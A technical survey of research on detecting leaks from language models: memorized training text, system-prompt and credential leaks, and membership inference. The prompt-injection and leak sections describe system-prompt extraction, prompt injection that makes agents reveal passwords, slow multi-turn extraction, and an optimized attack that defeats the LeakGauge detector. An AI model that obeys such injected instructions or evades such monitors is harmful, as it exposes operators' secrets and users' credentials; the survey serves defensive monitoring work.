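A monitor that detects only recall already under way would raise an alarm after the leak had begun, early enough to stop most of a newspaper article but probably too late for a password. Detecting the start of recall would be more useful, but that signal may differ between kinds of text. In addition, most of the examples that Lasy and colleagues print are one-line biographies of athletes, in which the memorized and new continuations differ by a stock word. The circuits may therefore partly reflect a choice between two common phrasings.

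### Separating recitation from other abilities

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that different memorized texts have something in common. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized text, it is high in a few directions, because a small change is enough to spoil an exact copy. These directions differ from text to text, so their high curvature mostly averages out over many texts. Directions that serve general skills matter for almost every text, so their average curvature stays higher. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected recitation to depend on the directions with low average curvature.

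To estimate the curvature for a weight matrix, they passed about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the activations **a** entering the matrix and the gradients **g** at its output, and averaged their products:

**A** = average of **aa**ᵀ  **G** = average of **gg**ᵀ

Each of these matrices has eigenvectors, directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, the amount of stretch. Pairing an eigenvector of **G** with one of **A** gives a direction in which the weights can change, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

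The original model recited 99.9 percent of the test passages exactly. After the curvature edit, it recited 3.4 percent of passages from its training data and 16.1 percent of a set of historical quotations. A rival method, trained to remove specific passages, left 60 percent of the quotations intact. The curvature edit used memorized examples only to choose which layers to change, so its success on the quotations suggests that the model recalls them through some of the same mechanisms as the other memorized passages.

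The edit also affected other abilities:

| Task | Share of the original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied document | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The directions that support recitation evidently also support arithmetic and factual recall. A monitor that tracks these directions might therefore raise a false alarm when a model adds up a bill or names a capital city.

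Merullo and colleagues also compared activations directly. At the input to layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. These are averages over many passages, so they don't show how often a threshold would misclassify a single passage.

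Attention heads also differ in how much recitation depends on them. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained an on-off switch for each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, aiming to turn off as many as possible without worsening the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. With 729 heads off, the model recited 473 passages, down from 5,540, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 10.08 to 9.16. Turning off 729 random heads reduced recitation further, to 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 146.82, so the model could barely write.

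Choosing the heads with a different benchmark produced a different set, and turning those off also suppressed most recitation. This suggests that no single small group of heads is responsible. Each test of general ability relied on the benchmark used to choose the heads, so the pruned models may have lost other skills, as Merullo and colleagues' model lost arithmetic.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found a signal that a monitor could read. In the original GPT-2 XL, heads put more than 95 percent of their attention on a single token 1.76 times as often for memorized text as for other text. But the sharper attention may simply accompany easy predictions, because the gap between the scores of the model's top two candidates for the next word was also much larger on memorized text (7.68, compared with 2.02). The researchers acknowledge this and leave a comparison with equally predictable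 text for later work.

### How much of a recited passage is ordinary prediction

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) avoided the problem of finding good controls by adding the text to be memorized to the training data themselves. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, but one copy also received, at regular intervals, passages from web pages published after the original training data was collected. The two copies were otherwise almost identical, so any difference in how they handled those passages came from having seen them.

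The researchers first patched the copy that had memorized the passages, replacing the vectors of the prompt's tokens, one at a time, with vectors from random text. Many of the recited tokens did not depend on the prompt, as they all should have if the prompt retrieved the passage as a single unit. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening one, and a direct object on its verb, as they would in any sentence. The model seems to recall some of the tokens and predict the others from general patterns of language. The other copy, which had not been trained on the passages, also correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens.

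Next, they moved activations from the copy that had seen the passages to the one that had not. Patching a single component could make the second copy produce the next token or two of a memorized passage, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the patches that produced the next token still worked when the second copy used its own weights for that layer's computation, even though those weights had never stored the passage. A few lower layers relied more on the first copy's weights and probably hold some of the memorized information. This fits Stoehr and colleagues' finding about the lower layers, though even there the separation was far from complete.

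Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation is so entangled with general language ability that it will be very hard to isolate. They tested methods for making GPT-Neo 125M forget a passage, including the sparse retraining of Stoehr and colleagues. The methods worked fairly well on the original prompts. But when the researchers shifted the prompts by a few tokens or replaced words with similar ones, then for two of the methods, the share of passages the model still recited in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. Evidently, the model could also recall the text using weights that those methods had not changed.

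This conclusion is a little too strong, because Merullo and colleagues later made an edit that removed most recitation while leaving logical reasoning almost untouched. The two studies agree if recall uses a few specialized mechanisms in addition to the ordinary ones. In that case, a signal should appear on only some of the tokens in a recited passage. Averaging over a few hundred tokens could make up for the gaps in a news article, but a password has too few tokens for that.

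### Guessed text and recalled text

Models may recite some passages with almost no recall. Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers on the attention weights of three Pythia models as they processed 64-token passages. The models could continue each memorized passage exactly from its first half. An earlier scheme had sorted such passages into those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a repeating or counting pattern, and rare passages with no such pattern. The classifiers put a third of the rare passages in the wrong category, most often with the patterned ones.

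The researchers got much better results with a simpler scheme. They called a memorized passage "guessed" if it follows an obvious pattern or if its second half overlaps heavily with its first, and "recalled" otherwise. One guessed passage is drawing code in which each line repeats the last with the numbers increased by one. One recalled passage is an excerpt from a news article with 783 copies in the training data. Guessed passages depended mostly on the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of Pythia 12B, while recalled passages depended mostly on the last few layers, where each token draws on the tokens just before it.

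Dentan and colleagues found that 54 percent of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' study were code. They suggest that the lower-layer head helps with guessing and may not be involved in every kind of memorization. Their suggestion is plausible, but they inferred each layer's role from their classifiers and did not test it by ablation.

Their counts also show how well attention weights would work as a detector. The classifiers recognized 88.8 percent of recalled passages, but they also labeled 4.2 percent of unmemorized passages and 6.5 percent of guessed passages as recalled. Dentan and colleagues deliberately trained the classifiers only briefly, so more training might improve these figures. Still, 4.2 percent is far above Carlini and colleagues' benchmark of 0.1 percent, and the classifiers need the whole passage before they can label it.

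### Text that appears only once in training

Private records are usually rare in the training data. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for memorized passages that appeared only once in the training data of two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They chose passages from early in training that a standard compression program could shrink by less than a fifth, which excluded repetitive text. At later points in training, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original.

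The number of edits went up and down with no clear trend, rather than growing as one would expect if the model were forgetting the passage. Some continuations went from needing more than 50 edits to needing fewer than 10, though the model had not seen the passage again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They could often recover one by adding a little random noise to all the model's weights, trying this 200 times and keeping the best result. The same procedure failed on passages that the model had not memorized or had never seen. Sampling 200 answers from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the latent memories. A developer could therefore test a model for a secret before release, find nothing, and have the secret surface after further training.

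Duan and colleagues tested only one signal, the loss, which was much lower for latent memories than for other passages. Low loss means high log-probability, so this signal measures the model's output. They did not test whether activations reveal latent memories.

The models had probably also seen some of these passages more than once. The search for duplicates looked for matches of at least 30 tokens, which misses copies with frequent small changes. Two of the printed examples, an automated notice from a chat channel and a blogger's disclaimer, are kinds of text that often circulate in slightly different versions. Huang and colleagues had examined rare passages that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorized and found that 54 percent were templates and 21 percent were variants of other texts. After they showed the same model a new passage once, it could reproduce only about 12 tokens in a row,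 or 5 if they had shuffled the words. Pythia's actual training used larger batches, which further weaken the effect of each passage.

The most recent evidence strengthens the case that models memorize some passages that have few copies in the training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) removed code and repetitive text, then compared rare memorized passages (at most five copies), common memorized passages (more than five), and unmemorized controls for each group. At various stages of Pythia's training, they simulated a training step on each passage and measured how closely the resulting change in the weights matched the direction that would most reduce the loss on that passage, with 1 being a perfect match. In Pythia 1B, the rare memorized passages scored about 0.25, the common ones 0.3 to 0.4,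 and the controls about 0.18.

They also found that training on other data tended to overwrite the common passages but had little effect on the rare ones. That could explain how a model can retain a passage without seeing it again, as Duan and colleagues reported. Changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers, removed the memorized text from the final model. But the study covered only 32 passages of each type, mostly natural English. Simulating a training step for every output would also be far too slow for a live monitor. The study suggests that rare memories develop differently in the weights, but it doesn't show that they produce distinct activations.

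### Moving a detector to another model

Most of these experiments used Pythia or GPT-Neo because their training data is public. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families, including Pythia, three generations of OLMo, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code.

Some signs appeared in all the families. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the activations at the first layer, the later layers partly corrected it, but less so on memorized text. The correct next token also became probable earlier in the network on memorized text, well before the last layer. Easily predicted text could also produce this second sign without memorization, and the researchers did not match the memorized and other text for predictability.

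To find which attention heads matter for recitation, researchers disabled each head in turn and counted how many tokens of a memorized passage changed. They then took the most important fifth of the heads for each kind of text, such as code or news, and measured the overlap between kinds. In all but two of the models, the average overlap was 14 to 29 percent, compared with about 11 percent for heads chosen at random. Between passages of the same kind, the overlap was 58 to 97 percent. Reciting code and reciting news therefore rely on largely different heads within the same model.

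In OLMo 3 32B, about 1.4 percent of the heads were important for every kind of text, while Pythia 12B and StarCoder 7B had no such heads. Those OLMo heads are the most promising place to look for a general sign of recall, though they may be just as important for ordinary writing.

The layers that matter most also vary between families. In Pythia, the importance of the attention heads falls steadily from the early layers to the late ones, whereas OLMo 2 also has many important heads in later layers. Models within a family closely resemble each other, as do the three generations of OLMo. A developer might therefore keep reading the same layers after an upgrade but would have to choose them again for a model from another family. The probe would need retraining in either case, because its weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on. A good result on Pythia is thus weak evidence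 that a detector would work on a commercial model with a different design and training data.

### Which leaks might have an internal marker

Internal signals are most likely to reveal recitation of a long passage that had many copies in the training data and would be hard to guess, such as a widely reprinted news article. Reciting such a passage seems to involve mechanisms that the model uses less in ordinary writing, and the passage's length gives a detector many chances to notice this. The detector would have to be trained on similar texts in the same model. It would also have to distinguish memorized passages from equally predictable text outside the training data, which none of these studies tested.

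Templates and boilerplate are poor candidates for detection because models produce them in much the same way as new text of the same form. But a template may contain a private detail, such as a patient's name on a standard form. The name is the part the model can't guess, so a useful detector would have to respond to those few tokens and ignore the surrounding text.

There is little evidence on passwords and other random strings. Huang and colleagues found that when a memorized passage has no clear structure, its tokens depend on more of the rare tokens in the prompt. A model can't use grammar to predict a random string, so reciting one might produce a purer recall signal than reciting prose. But the model would first have to memorize the string, which usually takes repetition, and the signal would last for only a few tokens. In the closest test so far, Rupa and Andy tried and failed to detect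 secrets planted in a very small model.

Repeating a secret from the prompt is more likely to produce a recognizable internal signal, because the model can copy the secret by attending to the original. In Dentan and colleagues' attention maps, a diagonal line appears when a continuation repeats part of the prompt, because each new token attends to the matching place in the earlier text.

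## Activation and probability signals for secrets in the prompt

When confidential text is in the prompt, the operator knows which text to protect. Before a reply goes out, a program can search it for the system prompt, the retrieved document or the password, using the same fingerprint matching that companies apply to outgoing email. This may be enough to catch word-for-word leaks.

Activations could warn of a leak before the model has written anything. They could also catch leaks that a text search misses, such as a system prompt translated into Chinese. The model copies these secrets from the prompt instead of recalling them from its weights. The hard part is distinguishing this from the copying of harmless text, which the model also does all the time. Slonski's repetition probe, for example, responds as readily to a customer's name as to a password.

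Leaks of this kind are common. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT, which found that 92.2 percent were vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. A leaked prompt can also enable further attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf through which attackers could use information from the prompt to misuse one of the agent's tools and steal configuration files.

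### Predicting a leak before the model answers

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, tested whether activations can predict system prompt leaks. They paired 212 system prompts from a public collection with 44 requests meant to extract them. A model answered each of the 9,328 pairs 17 times, once by always choosing its most probable token and 16 times by random sampling. The researchers labeled a pair as a leak if any of the 17 answers disclosed the main contents of the system prompt. They measured overlap in wording to find direct copies and used a language model to find translated or encoded ones. On GPT-4o, 37 percent of the pairs leaked, compared with 66 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

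They then trained linear probes on three open models. Each probe read activations at the last token of the input, just before the model began its answer, and predicted whether the pair would leak. About a fifth of the system prompts and a fifth of the attacks stayed out of the training set. The table gives the AUC:

| Model | Familiar prompts and attacks | New system prompts | New attacks | Both new |
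|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

Every example in this experiment is an attack, so a probe that only recognized malicious requests would score about 0.5. These probes distinguished attacks that work from attacks that fail, which is much closer to what a leak monitor needs. However, the evidence that they generalize to new attacks is weaker than it looks in the table, because only eight attacks were new. The probes also predict the risk of a leak rather than whether a particular reply will contain one. A pair that leaked once in 17 tries has the same label as one that leaked every time, so even a perfect probe would flag some requests that get a harmless reply.

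In a more practical test on Qwen2.5-7B, Dong and colleagues mixed ordinary questions with seven attacks that ask for the system prompt in translated or encoded form. The probe caught 89 percent of the leaks, and 91 percent of its alarms were real. That works out to about 90 false alarms in 3,850 cases without a leak, or a little over 2 percent. A search for overlapping wording caught 66 percent of the leaks, and a similar share of its alarms were real. A language model that read the answers caught nearly all the leaks, but a quarter of its alarms were false. The text search was at a disadvantage because the researchers chose attacks that it handles badly. They also didn't test a text classifier trained on the same examples, which would have shown how much of the probe's success came from the wording of the requests.

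### Passwords in an agent's context

AI agents often hold passwords and API keys in the same context as web pages and emails written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in these pages or emails, a technique called prompt injection, and tell the agent to reveal a password. If the instructions also tell the agent to encode the password, searching the output for the original string won't find it. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tried to detect such an attack from activations before the agent replies.

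Chauhan and Revankar read the activations at the last token of the prompt and at the position from which the model is about to write its first word. Both come after the password and the attack, so their activations can reflect how the attack makes the model use the password. If the password comes before the attack, the activations at the password's own tokens are the same whether or not an attack follows, because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it.

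At each of the last eight layers, they average the activation vectors from these positions to get a vector **z**. Beforehand, they run 500 harmless prompts through the model and record the mean *μ* and variance *σ*² of each entry in the vector. They then measure how far **z** is from this baseline:

distance = √( Σᵢ (*zᵢ* − *μᵢ*)² / (*σᵢ*² + 0.001) )

The formula gives more weight to changes in entries that normally vary little. It ignores correlations between entries, because 500 prompts are too few to estimate them for vectors with thousands of entries. Each of the eight layers gives one distance, and a neural network with only 9,473 parameters turns these distances into a decision. The researchers train this network on labeled harmless prompts and attacks.

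A distance measures how unusual the activations are, but not in what way. A strange but harmless request could also land far from the baseline, and the network has only the pattern across eight layers to tell it from an attack. The result therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report:

| Detector | AUC | False-positive rate |
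|---|---|---|
| Substring search of the output | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate search of the output | 0.80 | 11% |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 18% |
| Activations | 0.998 | 1.5% |

The false-positive rates come from 1,000 harmless prompts with similar tasks. The activation detector raised 15 false alarms on these prompts, a rate that would mean thousands a day in a busy service. In a second test, on a mixture of public attack collections, it caught 88 percent of attacks at the same 1.5 percent false-positive rate. The complete system, which adds two more monitors, caught 94 percent with a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent.

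The comparison with substring search probably overstates the advantage of using activations. An exact search for a known password should almost never flag harmless output, so a false-positive rate of 8 percent suggests that the search used a looser match. Chauhan and Revankar also describe their detector as separating harmless prompts from credential-seeking ones, whereas substring search checks the output. If the model refuses a credential-seeking prompt, the search is right to find no password, but scoring by prompt would count that as a miss.

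Chauhan and Revankar warn that their figures are not a guarantee for live services. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, but an operator may not. The method works only on models whose activations the operator can read, and they have not tested whether a detector trained on one model works on another. The method also does not check the arguments that an agent passes to other software in tool calls. They call this a severe blind spot because agents use credentials mostly in these calls.

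### Honeytokens and running totals

One of the additional monitors uses honeytokens, fake credentials that the system plants in the context. The real credentials stay in a separate store that only the agent's tools can read. No legitimate reply needs a fake credential, so if one appears in the output, that is nearly conclusive evidence of a leak. A text search can find it without access to the model.

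The fakes have to look real, or an attacker will skip them. For each type of credential, Chauhan and Revankar count how often each character follows each other character in real examples. They add random noise to the counts, so that no single real credential has much influence, and generate new strings from the result. If the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, and an attacker takes one at random, then

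P(detection) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the search misses a fake in the output. With one real password, four fakes and a miss rate of 1 percent, the system detects 79 percent of thefts. But if the prompt reveals which password opens the database, the attacker can take that one and avoid the fakes. In the mixed test, searching for honeytokens raised no false alarms but caught only 30 percent of attacks.

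The other monitor is for patient attackers. Someone who extracts a password one character at a time may never produce a reply that looks suspicious. Chauhan and Revankar therefore keep a running total of leakage over the whole conversation. After each reply, a trained network scores how well the reply fits the real secret and how well it fits 16 decoys. If *s* is the real secret's share of the total weight, the reply's leakage score in bits is

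score = log₂(17 × *s*)

The score is zero when the network can't distinguish the real secret from the decoys and gives it a share of 1/17, and about 4.09 bits when the network gives it a share of 1. The system blocks the reply when the running total reaches a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. Even a reply that reveals a whole password adds at most 4.09 bits, so the total can't trigger a block before the third reply, and the system has to rely on its other monitors to catch sudden leaks. The score is an estimate and doesn't set a firm limit on how much can leak.

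The monitor was tested on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight leak attempts per conversation. It detected 90 percent of the attacks, on average at turn nine, while LlamaGuard, which classified each turn separately, detected 12 percent. The attacks it missed came early in the conversation and ended before its running total reached the threshold. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation. The monitor blocked nothing by mistake, but every conversation contained an attack, so the test is weak evidence about whether it would wrongly block long, harmless conversations.

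*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for slow attacks in the user's messages. The system links each message to the most similar earlier one, and a neural network classifies the resulting pattern as repeated probing or ordinary follow-up questions. In tests with multi-turn conversations, it caught every attack, with false-positive rates of 1.3 to 3.4 percent. Because it uses only the user's messages, it doesn't need activations or the model's replies, but it can't detect instructions hidden in a retrieved document.

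### Reading probabilities instead of activations

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, get a similar signal from token probabilities. Their detector, LeakGauge, adds a fixed sentence after the user's request: "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt." The model doesn't write this sentence. It only processes it, and the detector records the log-probability of each token:

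*ℓₜ* = log P(*zₜ* | request, *z*₁, …, *zₜ*₋₁)

Here *zₜ* is the sentence's *t*-th token, and the request includes everything already in the context. An announcement that the system prompt will follow is a more likely continuation after an attempt to extract the prompt than after a question about geography. A neural network with fewer than 500 parameters converts the list of log-probabilities into a risk score. The system then discards the sentence and, if the score is low, lets the model answer as usual.

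Zhang and colleagues tested this on eleven open models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using a mix of attacks and harmless questions from search engine users. When both the attacks and the system prompts were new to the detector, the AUC ranged from 0.944 to 0.991. For retrieved documents, it ranged from 0.965 to 0.999.

They also removed the sentence and trained the same kind of network on the log-probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input itself. The table compares the two versions on four of the models. "New" means that the attack and the system prompt were both absent from training:

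| Model | With sentence, familiar | With sentence, new | Without sentence, familiar | Without sentence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.624 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.976 | 0.950 | 0.983 | 0.545 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.872 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.773 |

Without the sentence, the detector seems to learn the wording of particular attacks. A test limited to familiar attacks would not have revealed this, since both versions score above 0.95 on them. The content of the sentence also matters. Replacing it with "Let's plan a fun weekend trip together" lowered the AUC on new attacks and prompts by an average of 0.178. Another version replaced the announcement with the first 20 tokens of the secret. It did well in English, but its AUC on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.923 to 0.647 when the researchers translated the system prompts into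 Japanese and left those 20 tokens in English. The announcement scored 0.983 on the same Japanese prompts.

A comparison by Zhang and colleagues weakens the case for reading activations. They trained LeakGauge, which uses a few token probabilities, and Dong and colleagues' activation probe on one collection of attacks and tested both on another, using Llama 3.1 8B. LeakGauge had an AUC of 0.996 and the probe 0.995. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, LeakGauge detected 96.3 percent of attacks and the probe 94.7 percent. Two text classifiers trained on the same attacks detected 85 and 87 percent. The model's internal signals therefore carried useful information beyond the wording of the request, but a few token probabilities were enough to get all the benefit.

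LeakGauge was also faster, adding 10 milliseconds per request, compared with 71 for the probe. The probe was slower mostly because the standard serving software did not expose activations, so the researchers had to run a second copy of the model. A library such as Khatri's, which reads activations inside the serving software, should remove the need for that copy.

LeakGauge still requires control of the model, or at least a service that returns probabilities for any text the customer supplies. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) note in *PromptKeeper* that OpenAI's service gave probabilities only for the top five candidates for each token the model generated. A company that builds on a closed model may therefore be unable to use either method.

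An attacker who knows the sentence can also work around it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues let an automated attack optimize its requests with full access to the model. LeakGauge caught 78 percent of the successful leaks when the attack did not optimize against the detector's score, but only 8 percent when it did. With a second sentence added, detection was 98 percent when the attack targeted only the first sentence and 76 percent when it targeted both. Few attackers have full access to a commercial model, but anyone can have it with an open model.

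### Detecting a request and detecting a disclosure

LeakGauge's labels mark whether a request is an attack, not whether the model disclosed anything. This suits an operator who wants to block attackers. But a leak monitor that flags attacks would raise false alarms when the model refuses them, and would miss leaks in reply to innocent questions. Nayan and colleagues say that their system detects extraction behavior and can't determine whether a leak has occurred.

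Zhang and colleagues wrote 550 harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, including one that supplies an email and asks the model to split it into numbered paragraphs without changing the wording. LeakGauge flagged 5.6 percent of these requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 22.2 percent on GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters. When the researchers switched to the sentence "The user asks me to reproduce the system prompt," the false-positive rate rose to 8.9 percent on Llama and fell to 9.6 percent on GLM-5.2. The AUC rose from about 0.90 on both models to 0.965 on Llama and 0.986 on GLM-5.2. The new sentence describes what the user wants rather than what the model will do, so its higher AUC fits the view that LeakGauge mainly detects requests.

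Research on prompt injection shows that a detector can respond to features other than its intended target. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that flag malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. In the usual test, a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths, with no signals from the model, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the attack from the same conversations, standard probes still flagged a median of 80 percent of them, and 98 percent of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

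Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17 and 11 percent in applications the probes had seen during training. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probes still caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Chauhan and Revankar's harmless prompts involve tasks similar to those in their attacks, but they don't describe testing each attack prompt with only the malicious instruction removed, so their AUC of 0.998 could partly reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts.

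A probe can also find a secret in the activations when the model is not disclosing it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs to a transformer produce different activations, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations. A password in the prompt therefore leaves a readable trace even if the model is writing about an unrelated topic. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that linear probes can also detect injected instructions, even in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Such a probe shows that the model has read the instructions, but not whether it will follow them.

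Some evidence connects these signals to actual disclosure. Dong and colleagues' probes separated successful attacks from failed ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues took the average activation vector for attacks that leaked and subtracted the average for attacks that did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations generally raised both LeakGauge's score and the amount of protected text in the reply, and subtracting it lowered both. The score therefore responds to something inside the model that affects leaking. But all of these experiments either use only requests designed to extract a secret or compare such requests with questions unrelated to the secret.

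Accidental leaks are much less studied. A support assistant might quote an internal pricing rule to explain a refund, or paste one customer's details into a reply to another. Nobody has asked for a secret in these cases, so a detector of malicious requests would miss them. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that the working notes reasoning models write before answering often contain sensitive user data, which can slip into the answer. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that secrets can also leave statistical traces in outputs that never quote them.

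Jiang and colleagues' system, PromptKeeper, judges the reply instead of the request, so it also covers ordinary questions such as "How can you help me?" It computes the average log-probability of the reply's tokens and checks whether this value is more typical of replies the model writes with the system prompt or without it. If the reply seems to depend on the system prompt, the model writes a new reply using a harmless substitute prompt. The system doesn't refuse, because a refusal could confirm an attacker's guess about the prompt's contents.

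The drawback is that a system prompt is supposed to influence replies. A chatbot instructed to recommend recipes will write differently because of those instructions, even if it never reveals them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between protecting the prompt and following it. They also set their threshold by accepting that 5 percent of leaks will be missed, rather than by limiting false alarms. A monitor that sends alerts to people would need to set its threshold by the number of false alarms first.

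A monitor might be able to test more directly for disclosure of secrets in the prompt, because the operator knows which tokens contain them. It could measure how strongly each new token attends to those tokens as the model writes, which could distinguish copying a password from copying a customer's name. To test this, researchers would need harmless tasks in which the model has to consult a secret without revealing it, such as checking whether a password meets a length rule. They would also need accidental disclosures from ordinary work, labeled according to what the model wrote.

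## Membership inference from outputs and from internal states

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a given text. People use it to look for copyrighted books in the training data or to check whether a developer has succeeded in removing a text from a model. Most methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, so they are a natural baseline for any detector that reads activations.

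A program with no access to the model could have matched many of the seemingly strong early results. On fairer tests with ordinary web text, the usual methods do little better than guessing. Reported scores are much higher for attacks that read activations or attention, but almost all of those scores come from the older, flawed tests.

### Four ways to score a text

A membership inference attack gives each text a score and labels the text a member if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, which is the loss with its sign reversed:

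average = (1/*n*) × (log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁))

Take an invented sentence, "The clinic in Farley closed its doors on 9 March", and count each word as one token. Suppose a model gives the words these log-probabilities:

| The | clinic | in | Farley | closed | its | doors | on | 9 | March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −3.0 |

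They add up to −30, so the average is −3.0. The average alone is weak evidence of whether the model was trained on the text, because predictable text gets a high average either way. The word "ha" repeated ten times might average −0.9 in a model that never trained on that line.

The Zlib score is meant to correct for this by dividing the average by the text's size in bytes after compression with zlib, a common compression program. The clinic sentence compresses to about 56 bytes, which gives −3.0/56 = −0.054. The ten "ha"s compress to about 12 bytes, which gives −0.9/12 = −0.075. The clinic sentence now has the higher score and looks more like a member. Longer texts also compress to more bytes, so the score is only fair for comparing texts of similar length.

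*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the *k* percent least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability. With *k* = 20, the clinic sentence's score is the average of "Farley" and "clinic", or −7.0. If training on the sentence had raised "Farley" to −4.0, the Min-K% score would rise by 2 points, to −5.0, and the plain average by only 0.4. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to mislabel unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words.

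The fourth approach compares the model with other models. A cheap version uses a single smaller model as a yardstick for how hard the text is. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues proposed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, is much more thorough. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a large collection, so that about half of the models have seen any given text. The attacker then checks which group the target model's loss *ℓ* resembles:

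score = p(*ℓ* | trained on the text) / p(*ℓ* | not trained on the text)

Suppose that reference models average −3.0 on the clinic sentence if they trained on it and −3.5 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups. If these values follow a bell curve, the target model's −3.0 is about seven times as likely in the first group, so its LiRA score is about 7. A score of 1 would be no evidence either way. LiRA comes closest to the definition of memorization because it estimates what the model would have done without the text, but training dozens of large models costs far more than most attackers can afford.

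### A classifier that never consults the model

Testing an attack requires texts known to be in the model's training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members). Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* uses dates to separate the two. Its benchmark, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members, for any model trained between those dates.

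The dates in WikiMIA's texts made membership much easier to infer than it should have been, as Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). Their program finds the latest date mentioned in a text and labels the text a member if that date is before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it identified 52.3 percent of WikiMIA's members without using a model. The best published attack, which used one, had identified 43.2 percent.

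They then trained a word-count classifier, which records how often each word appears in a text, ignores the order, and learns which words are typical of each group. It caught 94.7 percent of the members in the part of the data that it had not trained on. Das and colleagues call such methods blind because they never consult the model. They beat the best reported attack on all eight collections they examined, including these six:

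| Collection | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, neighboring months | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
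| LAION-MI image captions | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |

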